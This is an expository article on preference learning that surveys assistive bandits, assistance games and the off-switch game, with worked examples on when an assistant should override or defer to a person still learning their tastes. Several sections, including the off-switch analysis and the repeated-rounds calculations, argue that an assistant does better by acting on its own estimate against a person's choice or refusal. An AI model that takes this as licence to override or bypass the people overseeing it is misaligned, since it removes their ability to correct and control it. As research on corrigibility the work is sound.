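# When an assistant should override a person who is still learning what they want

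## The problem and the model used to study it

People often find out how good something is for them only by living with it. Someone setting up a desk at home may put the screen by the window for a week, move it to the wall and raise the chair before they have an opinion about any of it. Suppose an assistant, meaning an AI system or robot that tries to serve this person's interests, watches where they put things and has to decide whether to leave the desk alone or rearrange it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They point out that an assistant will draw wrong conclusions if it takes every arrangement as a sign of what the person likes, since some of the arrangements were experiments. An assistant that allows for the experimenting can also set up a layout that is better for the person's posture and that they would never have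 tried.

The question belongs to preference learning, the part of economics and computer science in which researchers infer what people want from what they choose. Most work in this field assumes people are noisily optimal, meaning that they know what is best for them and pick it most often, with random slips. A learner, however, does not yet know how good each option is for them. The assistant overrides the learner when it carries out an option other than the one the learner picked, or chooses before the learner can. It defers when it lets the learner's choice stand. Researchers combined two older models, the bandit problem and the assistance game, to work out when overriding helps.

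### The bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options of unknown worth. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and refers to a gambler who must repeatedly decide which machine in a row to play. The problem was originally motivated by clinical trials, which Thompson had in mind in 1933, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient with a disease (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*).

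In the standard version there are N options, or arms. Each option k has its own probability distribution of rewards, with mean μₖ, and the player knows none of these distributions. In each round the player picks one option and sees its random reward, but doesn't learn what the other options would have given. The distributions stay the same throughout, so only the player's knowledge changes between rounds. The player must choose between exploiting, which means taking the option with the best record so far, and exploring, which means trying an option in order to learn about it. Exploring usually means giving up some reward now, and it is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to use what the player discovers.

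Analysts score a player by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Write μ* for the mean of the best option and Tₖ(n) for the number of times the player chose option k in the first n rounds. Then

regret(n) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) · Tₖ(n).

Each option adds to regret the gap between its mean reward and the best option's, multiplied by the number of times the player chose it. For example, a person might choose between two desk layouts, each of which leads to either a good working day (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0). Layout A gives a good day 70% of the time and layout B 50%. Thirty days at B add 30 × 0.2 = 6 units of regret. The number of good days the person actually had in those thirty doesn't change this figure, because the formula compares means.

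The weakest standard of success is consistency, which means that the average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. A greedy learner, who always picks the option that has looked best so far, does not meet this standard. Suppose the person tries each layout for one day, and A happens to give a bad day and B a good one, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A's average is then 0. B's average can shrink but never reach 0, so the greedy learner stays with B forever and loses 0.2 a day. One sure remedy, which Chan and colleagues mention, is to keep trying every option forever, but less and less often, and to pick the best-looking option the rest of the time.

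Consistency leaves open how fast regret may grow. The answer for a good player is logarithmically, and Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies in stochastic multi-armed bandit problem*, give a short argument for why nobody should expect less. Consider a player who knows there will be n rounds, tries every option s times, and then commits to the one with the best average. Let p be the probability that this commitment is a mistake. If the player commits correctly, the only loss comes from the trial phase and is proportional to s. If not, the player loses something in nearly every remaining round, and the loss is proportional to n. Expected regret therefore has the form

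c₁(1 − p)s + c₂pn,

with c₁ and c₂ constants. The probability p falls exponentially as s rises, roughly as exp(−Δ²s/2σ²), where Δ is the gap between the two best options and σ the standard deviation of the best option's reward. To keep the second term from growing, the player needs p to shrink about as fast as 1/n, and that takes a number of trials s proportional to ln n. The first term is then proportional to ln n as well. For the desk, with a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, the exponent gives s ≈ 12.5 ln n. That is some 86 trial days per layout for a desk that will serve 1,000 days, and 173 for one that will serve a million. Much less testing risks a permanent mistake, and much more is itself the larger cost.

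Lai and Robbins proved a general version in 1985, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reproduce the proof for rewards of 0 or 1. It applies to any player who, on every possible problem, chooses each inferior option a number of times that grows more slowly than any positive power of n. For such a player regret must in the long run grow at least as fast as

ln n · Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) / kl(μₖ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior options and kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples distinguish a success rate of p from one of q. For the two layouts kl(0.5, 0.7) is about 0.087, so regret grows at least like 2.3 ln n. The proof compares two worlds. In one of them A is the better layout. In the other, A is the same as before but B is slightly better than A. A player who does well everywhere must spend most days at B in the second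 world. Until they have spent a number of days at B on the order of ln n, though, they cannot reliably tell which world they are in. They must therefore give B that many days in the first world too, where the days are wasted.

The condition on the player matters because someone who sits at layout A every day out of habit has no regret if A happens to be best. Salomon and colleagues prove a weaker result for all strategies, that each one has at least one problem on which its regret grows no slower than logarithmically. They also show that consistency in the average sense used here does not by itself force logarithmic regret on every problem.

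Players can reach the logarithmic rate with a family of strategies known as upper confidence bounds. The player adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks each time the player tries it and grows slowly while they neglect it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that regret under this rule stays within a constant multiple of ln n. Logarithmic regret is therefore what a competent player achieves when they see the rewards, and it is the standard for judging a pair in which the one who makes the final decision does not see them.

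### The assistance game

The bandit problem has a single player, and an assistant adds a second. An older approach to such an assistant was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and computes a reward function that would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this as a way to build a helpful machine. The first is that a robot that watches somebody's mornings and adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective the person's reward from the start. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes the person is acting alone, but a person who wanted the robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, instead of just making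 a cup as efficiently as possible.

Their alternative is a game for two players with identical payoffs, now usually called an assistance game. Its ingredients are

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and a fixed parameter θ that encodes what the person values;
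- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The starting state and θ are first drawn at random. The person sees θ, while the assistant knows only the prior probability of each value. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. They share the same reward, but the assistant never observes it. The formal definition allows the assistant's strategy to depend only on the history of states and actions, so it can learn about θ only from what the person does.

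Because the payoffs are identical, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, so the designer need not program in either as a separate goal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the person ignores the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that interprets this as ordinary optimal behaviour can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot interprets this as a sign of near-indifference,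 it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

The sacrifice makes sense only for someone who knows that θ is 0.52. A person who has never used a paperclip or a staple doesn't know this and so can't convey it. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell describes the 2016 game as the simplest base case of an assistance game and says one of its assumptions is that the person knows their own goal. He adds that the game people face with advanced systems involves many people, rewards that change over time, and a lot of partial information.

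### When the person does not know the reward either

Chan's senior thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keeps nearly all of this definition but changes what the players observe. Neither player now observes θ. After each step the person observes the reward, but the assistant still does not. The person therefore learns about their own reward function from experience, starting from whatever they initially believed. The 2016 game is the special case in which the first reward signal the person receives fully reveals θ.

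This change affects what the assistant can infer from a choice. A choice in the 2016 game is evidence about θ, but in Chan's game it is only indirect evidence about θ, because it reflects the learner's current beliefs, which come from the rewards the learner has received. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in their game the assistant can act optimally while tracking only the current state and a probability distribution over θ. Chan points out that this is not enough in the new game, where the assistant must also keep a running estimate of what the learner believes.

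The assistant's actions still produce reward, but they now also determine what the learner experiences, and therefore how useful the learner's next choice is as evidence. An assistant that makes tea one morning and coffee the next is also helping the person learn which they prefer. Chan's small game of tea and coffee is built around this effect, and he suggests that the same structure applies to helping a customer order at a restaurant or an office worker learn new software.

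Chan and colleagues then cut the general game down to a repeated choice. The assistive bandit has no changing world state, only N options, a space Θ of possible reward parameters, and a known probability distribution over Θ from which chance selects θ before the first round. Each round t runs as follows:

1. The learner picks an option hₜ, on the basis of the options that the assistant has carried out so far and the rewards that followed.
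2. The assistant sees the pick and carries out an option aₜ, which may or may not be the same one. It can base this decision on every pick up to and including hₜ and on every option it carried out before.
3. The learner sees which option the assistant carried out and what reward it paid. The assistant sees no reward.

Suppose there are three desk layouts. On Monday the learner asks for layout 1, but the assistant sets up layout 2, and the learner has a good day. On Tuesday the learner asks for layout 2. The assistant must infer how Monday went from its own substitution and this new request. The request shows that Monday went well if the learner always stays with what worked the day before and drops what didn't, but it is only weak evidence if the learner tends to ask for layouts at random.

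The goal is to minimize the pair's expected regret, regardless of how well the learner would do alone. The pair need never do worse than the unaided learner, since the assistant can always carry out the learner's choice. The pair also cannot do better than the best possible bandit player who sees every reward, since the assistant has no information about θ that such a player lacks.

### Three ways to share the choice

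The protocol above is the interception form, which Chan and colleagues compare to teleoperation, where a person steers a machine that need not obey every command. The interception form is special because the assistant sees the learner's pick in every round, even when it then does something else. The picks therefore need not be sensible choices, since a learner who expects the assistant to decide anyway can use a pick purely as a message.

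In the turn-taking form, the learner and the assistant choose in alternate rounds, and each choice stands. Chan and colleagues expect this form to be harder because the assistant has to act in early rounds, when it has seen almost nothing. The learner also has to act in late rounds, when the pair may already have identified the best option and a random mistake by the learner can only make the outcome worse.

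In the preemptive form, the assistant moves first. It either carries out an option itself or hands the round to the learner, and it finds out what the learner would pick only by handing over the round. The assistant therefore faces a dilemma much like the bandit player's. Deferring gives it information about the learner's preferences but risks a bad choice, while acting uses the information it already has. Chan had described this form in 2017 under the name "collaborative bandits", with an optional small penalty each time the assistant consults the learner.

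The form affects what the learner gives up to communicate. Under interception, a misleading or exploratory pick does no damage if the assistant ignores it. Under turn-taking and preemption, the learner lives with the consequences of every pick the assistant sees, and so loses something by making a pick only to send a message. The learner cannot refuse what the assistant has decided to carry out in any of the three forms, so models in which the assistant only makes suggestions need a different set-up.

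### What the model holds fixed

Later results about the assistive bandit rest on a handful of commitments, some of them easy to miss behind the desk example.

Chan and colleagues begin by noting that people's preferences change with experience, but in their formal model the rewards, θ, are fixed and only the learner's estimate of them changes. Under this model, a person who hates olives at ten and loves them at thirty was either wrong about olives at ten or unlucky with the ones they tried. That may be the right way to describe someone learning whether they like a new chair, but it is doubtful for a taste that develops because somebody keeps serving the dish. Studying help that changes what a person values requires other models.

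Every round in the model offers the same options on the same terms, and a bad round affects later ones only through what was learned from it. Forced exploration therefore does less harm in the model than it often would in practice. An assistant can impose an uncomfortable layout for a day without lasting harm, but nobody can try out a career or a surgical operation and then start again from the same place. Chan and colleagues list the lack of a changing environment as a significant limitation and propose versions with states as the natural next step.

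The model assumes that the learner sees every result immediately and as a clear number, including the results of options they never asked for. Without this, overriding could not teach them anything. The assumption could fail in the desk example if a layout strains the back only after several months. The daily reward the learner perceives would then not be the one that matters, and neither player could discover this within the model.

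The assistant sees only the learner's choices. It cannot ask the learner how the day went, notice a grimace or consult ratings. Most real assistants could ask questions, so the model is stricter than real life. This restriction isolates the problem of learning from choices alone. It also means that a negative result about the assistive bandit does not necessarily apply to an assistant that can talk to the person it serves.

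The analysis also needs a model of how the learner chooses. Chan and colleagues take simple rules from the bandit literature as the learner's strategies and compute the assistant's best response to each. They acknowledge that these rules stand in for real human behaviour, which nobody has fully described.

The reward in an assistive bandit depends only on which option the assistant carries out. A layout is worth the same to the learner whether they chose it or the assistant imposed it, so a calculation that favours overriding the learner gives no weight to their loss of say. The reward function in the 2017 game takes both players' actions as inputs, so it could include a penalty for being overruled.

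## A worked example with two drinks

Chan's 2017 thesis includes a game small enough to solve by hand. Every morning a learner wants one hot drink, tea or coffee. Before they get up, the assistant can make tea, make coffee or make nothing. If it makes nothing, the learner prepares a drink themselves. One drink is worth 1 to the learner and the other 0. The better drink never changes, and at the start both players think it is equally likely to be tea or coffee. Preparing a drink subtracts 0.1 from the learner's payoff, but having the assistant make it subtracts nothing. The game has the preemptive form, so the assistant sees the learner choose only on mornings when it makes nothing.

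Most adults know whether they like tea, and Chan calls the example quite unrealistic. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the project, offers better examples in durian, cilantro and bell peppers, which are hard to judge without trying them. The advantage of the two drinks is that tasting one reveals the value of both. The values always add up to 1, so a learner who finds that tea is worth 0 knows that coffee is worth 1.

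Suppose the learner picks at random on the first day and, after that, makes the drink they prefer whenever they get to choose. The game lasts 15 days, as in Chan's experiments, and every day counts equally. Chan's thesis gives daily averages, so the 15-day totals in this section are new calculations from the rules of the game.

### When to trust a choice

Four strategies for the assistant give these expected totals:

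| What the assistant does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Days 3–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a drink | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Lets the learner choose on day 1, then makes that drink for ever | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Lets the learner choose on days 1 and 2, then makes the day-2 drink for ever | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 14.3 |
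| Makes either drink on day 1, lets the learner choose on day 2, then makes that drink for ever | 0.5 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 14.4 |

Copying the first choice does far worse than leaving the learner alone. The learner averages 7.4, but ends up with 14.9 if the first drink happened to be the right one and −0.1 if it wasn't. In the bad case, they know after the first cup that they wanted the other drink, but they never get to act on this because the assistant serves the wrong one every morning from then on.

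The same strategy would be ideal for someone who already knew their taste. Their first choice would be correct, and they would get 0.9 on day one and 1 on each of the other fourteen days, for a total of 14.9. With a learner, the assistant would do slightly better to ignore the first choice and make tea every day, for an expected 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, because the learner's first choice is random and making it reduces the total by 0.1. Chan and colleagues later proved that copying a learner can also fail forever in a bandit problem.

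Waiting for the second choice instead of the first raises the total by 6.9, from 7.4 to 14.3. Making the drink on day one adds only 0.1, by sparing the learner some work on a morning when their choice would not have shown what they wanted. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from when the assistant starts to treat a choice as evidence, rather than from how early it starts to help.

There is also little to gain beyond 14.4. A single player who saw the rewards and had no preparation penalty would expect 14.5, because they would still have to guess on the first day. The best assistant falls 0.1 short of that because the learner incurs a penalty of 0.1 for making the one informative drink. An assistant that never defers gets 7.5, so never deferring would be better than deferring once only if this penalty exceeded 7.

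A more general result supports trusting later choices over earlier ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the rewards, and who must guess the best option in every round. The observer's simplest strategy is to name whatever the learner chose last. If the learner's regret never exceeds some bound f, the regret of these guesses never exceeds f + 1. In the drinks game the learner makes at most one bad choice, on day one. The observer can then be wrong at most twice, once on day one before seeing any choice and once on day two by repeating the learner's mistake. However, this observer never interferes, so it keeps seeing new choices that can correct its guesses. An assistant that makes the drink itself stops seeing new choices, so it has to be sure that the last one it saw was informed.

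The assistant helps only modestly in this version of the game. The best strategy beats leaving the learner alone by 1.4, entirely because the learner doesn't have to prepare a drink on fourteen mornings. If preparing a drink carried no penalty, the learner could expect 14.5 alone, and no assistant could improve on that.

### A learner who never tries the other drink

Chan's second version removes the cost and makes the learner greedy. The learner is modelled as a Q-learner, a standard program that keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and adjusts it after every result. Both estimates start at −1, which is lower than the value of either drink. Because the estimates are equal, the learner picks at random on the first morning. The chosen drink's estimate then rises whether the drink is worth 1 or 0, since both values are higher than −1. The other drink's estimate stays at −1, so the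 greedy learner never tries it.

Half of these learners find the good drink by chance and get 15 over the fifteen days, while the other half get 0. The average is 7.5, or 0.5 a day.

The assistant can repair this by making tea one day and coffee the next. Together, those two days bring exactly 1, whichever drink is the good one. The learner then has a realistic estimate of both and chooses correctly for the remaining 13 days, so the total is 1 + 13 = 14. The assistant never needs to work out what the learner likes, and it isn't needed after the second day.

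The best strategy from the original game doesn't help here. If the assistant makes tea on day one and watches on day two, this learner makes tea again whether it was good or bad, so the second choice, which was reliable evidence in the original game, now gives the assistant no information. The assistant then serves tea forever, and the expected total is 7.5, the same as with no help.

The two learners differ in what they expect of a drink they haven't tasted. In his experiments, Chan models the original learner as greedy too, but with starting estimates of 0.5. This is between the two possible results, so the learner switches drinks after a bad cup and has no reason to switch after a good one. This neutral learner therefore corrects a bad start without help. The pessimistic learner starts with estimates of −1, so even a bad cup is better than what they expect from the other drink, and they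 will try the other drink only if someone else gives it to them.

A learner with estimates above 1 would try both drinks without any help, because even the good one would disappoint them, and would also reach 14. Programmers deliberately use high starting values for this purpose. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* describes them as one way to make a greedy program explore, but warns that the program may overrate options for a long time with no evidence that they are good. For fast learning, it advises setting the starting values as close as possible to the program's final values.

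Learners without the tea drinker's pessimism can need an override too. Neutral estimates are enough in this game because the same drink always gives the same result, but when results vary, a neutral greedy learner can also get stuck after an unlucky first try, as with the two desk layouts. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites work in which greedy choice typically has some chance of permanent failure in bandit problems. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which studies many people who choose in turn and learn from one another's results, finds that people with any degree of pessimism are about as likely to fail as unbiased people.

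### Whether people get stuck like this

There is some experimental evidence that they do. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, had 646 people play an online shopping game for money. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, the players spent a small budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points, or on invented fruits worth between 50 and 80. Until they bought a fruit, they had only a starting guess at its value, and the guess could be too high or too low. A player whose guess was 85 for a fruit worth 55 would probably buy it, then go back to bread. But a player whose guess was 45 for a fruit worth 75 might never buy it, and so never learn its value.

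Players sampled most but not all of the fruits. Their losses from untried goods shrank over the rounds but levelled off above zero. Their beliefs about the goods became too pessimistic on average, because they corrected their high guesses by buying the goods but left their low guesses untested. One of the economists reports missing out on celeriac for years in this way. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig derive the same pattern mathematically, with choices eventually settling, but not necessarily on what the person would like best.

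These players were less stubborn than Chan's pessimist. They picked the basket that looked best given their current beliefs only 61% of the time, and some of their other choices were consistent with deliberate experiments. Leaving a fruit untried can also be sensible when few rounds remain, and players with shorter games did try less. But the study gives an assistant good reason to distrust steady habits. As Delaney and colleagues point out, a person who has stopped trying new things makes stable choices whether or not they know their own tastes.

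Forced trials have helped people outside the laboratory as well. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, examined a strike on the London Underground that made many commuters find new routes. Some changed their route for good, which suggests that their old one had not been the best available. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information was at least part of the problem. The strike was a crude intervention, though, because it also disrupted commuters who already had the best route.

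An assistant faces the same trade-off when it can't tell which kind of learner it has. In the drinks game with no preparation cost, leaving the learner alone yields 14.5 if they are neutral and 7.5 if they are pessimistic. Making each drink once and then stepping back yields 14 in both cases. An unnecessary trial therefore loses 0.5, and omitting a necessary one loses 6.5. If these are the only two options, the forced trial is better when the chance of a pessimistic learner exceeds 1 in 14. For a game of n days the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so in a three-day game the assistant should intervene only if the learner is more likely than not to be pessimistic.

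### Three effects of an override

The sums above combine three separate effects, which any override can have.

An override changes today's reward. When the assistant makes the first day's drink in the original game, the learner's reward is 0.1 higher because they don't have to prepare one. On day two, the neutral learner already knows what they like and would get 0.9 by choosing. The assistant doesn't know yet, so a drink it makes is worth only 0.5 on average, and overriding lowers the learner's reward by 0.4.

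Overriding the learner also changes what they find out, which is the whole benefit for the pessimistic learner. If they have tea on day one and the assistant makes coffee on day two, the expected reward for day two doesn't change, because coffee is no more likely to be good than a second cup of tea. But the learner now knows both drinks, which is worth an extra 0.5 a day for the remaining 13 days, or 6.5 in total. The neutral learner gains nothing from the coffee, because they had already learned everything from the tea.

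This effect gives whoever picks the trials considerable power. If the assistant makes coffee on day one and then steps back, the pessimistic learner will drink coffee for the rest of the game. The expected total is still 7.5, but the assistant has chosen the learner's habit, and a coffee seller might benefit from that choice. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) study this power in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* and observe that firms, digital platforms and policymakers often design the experiences through which consumers discover their preferences.

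Finally, an assistant that overrides the learner doesn't see what they would have chosen. On day one the choice would have revealed nothing about their preference, so the assistant loses no information by acting first. On day two the neutral learner's choice would have revealed their preference. If the assistant overrides them that day and defers on day three instead, the loss is 0.1, because the learner has to prepare a drink on a morning when the assistant could otherwise have served the right one. If the assistant never defers, it keeps guessing for the last 13 days and the loss is 6.5. The pessimistic learner would have repeated the first drink on day two anyway, so overriding them that day loses no information.

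Under interception, the assistant sees every pick, so this last loss disappears. In the drinks game, the assistant does best by overriding the learner while their choices are uninformed, deferring once they have tasted enough to choose well, and then serving what they chose. The neural networks Chan trained on the game learned the same order, forcing one drink on the neutral learner and two on the pessimistic one.

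## Deferring to a choice the person may have got wrong

In the drinks game, the assistant could work out from the rules which of the learner's choices were informed. An assistant usually has much less information. It is considering one action and isn't sure the person would be glad of it, and if it asks, the person may not know either.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces this situation to three possible moves. The paper studies whether a machine would let people switch it off, but the game fits any assistant that can leave a decision to someone else. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, for a payoff of U; stop, for a payoff of 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it (U) or stop it (0). As in any assistance game, both players want what is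 best for the person. The person knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it.

If the person always judges correctly, they stop the action only when U is negative and allow it only when it does them good. Deferring therefore avoids the losses the assistant would cause by acting without asking, and keeps the gains it would miss by stopping. It is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both whenever the assistant thinks U could have either sign.

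The same comparison works for any person. Write π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The advantage of deferring over the better of the two alternatives is

Δ = min{ E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] }.

The first term is the advantage of deferring over acting, and the second is the advantage of deferring over stopping. If the person allows exactly the actions that are good for them, neither term can be negative.

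The following example does not come from any of the papers. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and stopping yields 0. Deferring to someone who knows the value, and who stops the action when it is bad, yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage of deferring shrinks as the action becomes more likely to be good, but it doesn't reverse. At a probability of 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and deferring yields 9.9.

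The argument requires the person's answer to depend on U, the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with lightning, which might strike the switch whatever U is. If the answer is "go ahead" with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting yields p times the action's average value, which is never more than the better of acting and stopping. In the example, letting a fair coin decide yields 1 on average.

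### When the person misjudges the action

People's judgment falls somewhere between perfect and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Something may well go wrong with the car, but the toddler couldn't recognise it.

In the example, suppose the person judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

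0.6 · q · 10 − 0.4 · (1 − q) · 10 = 10q − 4.

Deferring to the person is better than stopping if q, the probability that the person is right, exceeds 0.4, and better than acting if q exceeds 0.6. A person who is right 55% of the time beats chance, but the assistant still does better by acting on its own estimate.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the general version. The assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good (e₊) and when bad (e₋), and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case (r₊ and r₋). The expected value of deferring is

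P(U ≥ 0) · r₊ · e₊ + P(U < 0) · (1 − r₋) · e₋.

The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the last line of the proof is correct. The corrected formula holds for any distribution of U and any pattern of mistakes.

Separating r₊ from r₋ matters because wrongly refusing and wrongly approving are different mistakes. With the example's numbers, deferring beats acting if 4r₋ is greater than 6(1 − r₊), so the losses the person prevents must exceed the gains they turn down. If they catch every bad action, deferring is better than acting as long as they refuse fewer than two thirds of the good ones, but if they catch only half of the bad actions, that limit falls to a third. A pessimist who refuses everything unfamiliar catches every bad action but also turns down every good one, so deferring to them yields 0.

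Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes differently. Their person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone they are. At β = 0 they are always right, and as β grows they approach a fair coin. In the example, q stays above 0.6 as long as β is below about 25. If the assistant's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

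Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which permission becomes more likely as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person reverses what the assistant would have done by itself. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the person's answers closely follow the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the reversals were random.

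Under this model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That fits someone who knows their own taste and sometimes slips, but not a learner who has never tried the option. If the learner has no other clue to its value, they are as likely to refuse a very good option as a very bad one. Then π′ is zero, the first term disappears, and deferring can't improve on the assistant's own best guess. The case for deference in the off-switch game therefore depends on what the person already knows about this particular action, and they may know nothing about an option they haven't tried.

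### An assistant that is too sure of itself

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken person as trying to minimise their own utility, which is a strange way to represent a mistake. In their own version, the person makes mistakes because random noise affects how good each option seems to them. They also want the assistant to learn its beliefs from the person, who first reports some comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The assistant estimates the person's taste from these reports, so it can be wrong as well. It then decides whether to replace the best recipe so far with a new one, keep the old one, or let the person choose.

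Their results fall into four cases:

| | The person always judges correctly | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is certain of the value | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| The assistant is uncertain | Deferring is best | It depends on the size of the uncertainty and the errors |

If sending messages carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. An uncertain assistant defers only when it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty.

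Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a person's taste from 30 noisy comparisons. When the assistant kept only its single best estimate of that taste, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. When it also tracked how uncertain the estimate was, it sometimes deferred, and three ways of computing the uncertainty gave similar results. All the versions learned from the same 30 comparisons, but the first had no way to represent the possibility that the person had information it lacked.

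Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it as uncertain as possible is therefore no solution, because extra uncertainty makes it defer more but help less. The loss in value grows with the number of actions it could choose from.

A robot that has just failed at a task faces the same decision with the roles reversed. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) fixes the quality of the human's answer (right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%) and varies how often the robot's own diagnosis is right. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should act if its accuracy is above about 59%, but this threshold rises to 82% when the penalty for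 asking is low and falls to 24% when it is high. The relevant accuracy is the robot's own, even if a better diagnostic program exists elsewhere.

An assistant can also underestimate the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who must choose between two options they can't compare, and who may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes people can always rank their options will mistakenly treat this as an error and defer less. Someone who hasn't yet formed a view of two desk layouts could look unreliable for the same reason.

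### When the same decision comes round again

So far the decision happens once, and nobody learns anything useful from the assistant's action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation that the person's response is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were another source, the assistant might bypass the person, gather the information, and only then decide whether to go ahead. For someone who is still learning, a trial is another source, although it informs the person rather than the assistant.

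Suppose the decision from the example comes up in each of T rounds. The action's value never changes, and the person learns it from a single trial and judges correctly from then on. If they refuse at the start, they learn nothing and refuse in every later round. The assistant can either defer from the first round or act once and defer afterwards. This calculation is also new.

If the assistant defers at once, the person correctly allows a good action with probability 0.6q and enjoys it for all T rounds. They wrongly allow a bad one with probability 0.4(1 − q), but they suffer it only once. The total is

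6qT − 4(1 − q) = q(6T + 4) − 4.

If the assistant acts once and then defers, a good action pays in every round and a bad one hurts once, so the total is 6T − 4. Deferring at once is better only if

q > 6T / (6T + 4).

The threshold is 0.6 for one round, as before, 0.75 for two, and about 0.94 for ten. It rises because wrongly approving a bad action loses 10 once, while wrongly refusing a good one loses 10 in every round. When many rounds remain, the assistant should defer to a first refusal only if the person is almost certain to be right.

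The result changes when a bad trial does more damage. If the loss is 30 instead of 10, deferring immediately yields 6qT − 12(1 − q) and acting once yields 6T − 12. Over two rounds these are 24q − 12 and 0, so deferring is better when q exceeds 0.5. The table shows how reliable the person must be for deferring immediately to beat every alternative, including never taking the action. In the last column, a bad action loses 10 a round, but nobody can stop it once it has begun.

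| Rounds | Bad trial loses 10 | Bad trial loses 30 | Loses 10 a round and can't be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

With a loss of 30 and only one round, the assistant shouldn't act uninvited, because acting yields −6 on average. Deferring is then better than stopping only if the person is reliable enough, with q above two thirds. With two rounds, the trial just breaks even, and with three or more it is worth making if the person is unreliable enough. A trial that loses on average in the first round can therefore still be worthwhile if enough rounds follow and the person can abandon the action when it turns out badly.

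The last column removes that condition, and the threshold stays at 0.6 however long the game lasts. Finding out that the action was a mistake is useless if nobody can act on the discovery. An assistant that imposes an unfamiliar breakfast can argue that the result will help with choosing later breakfasts, but it can't make that argument for imposing an operation.

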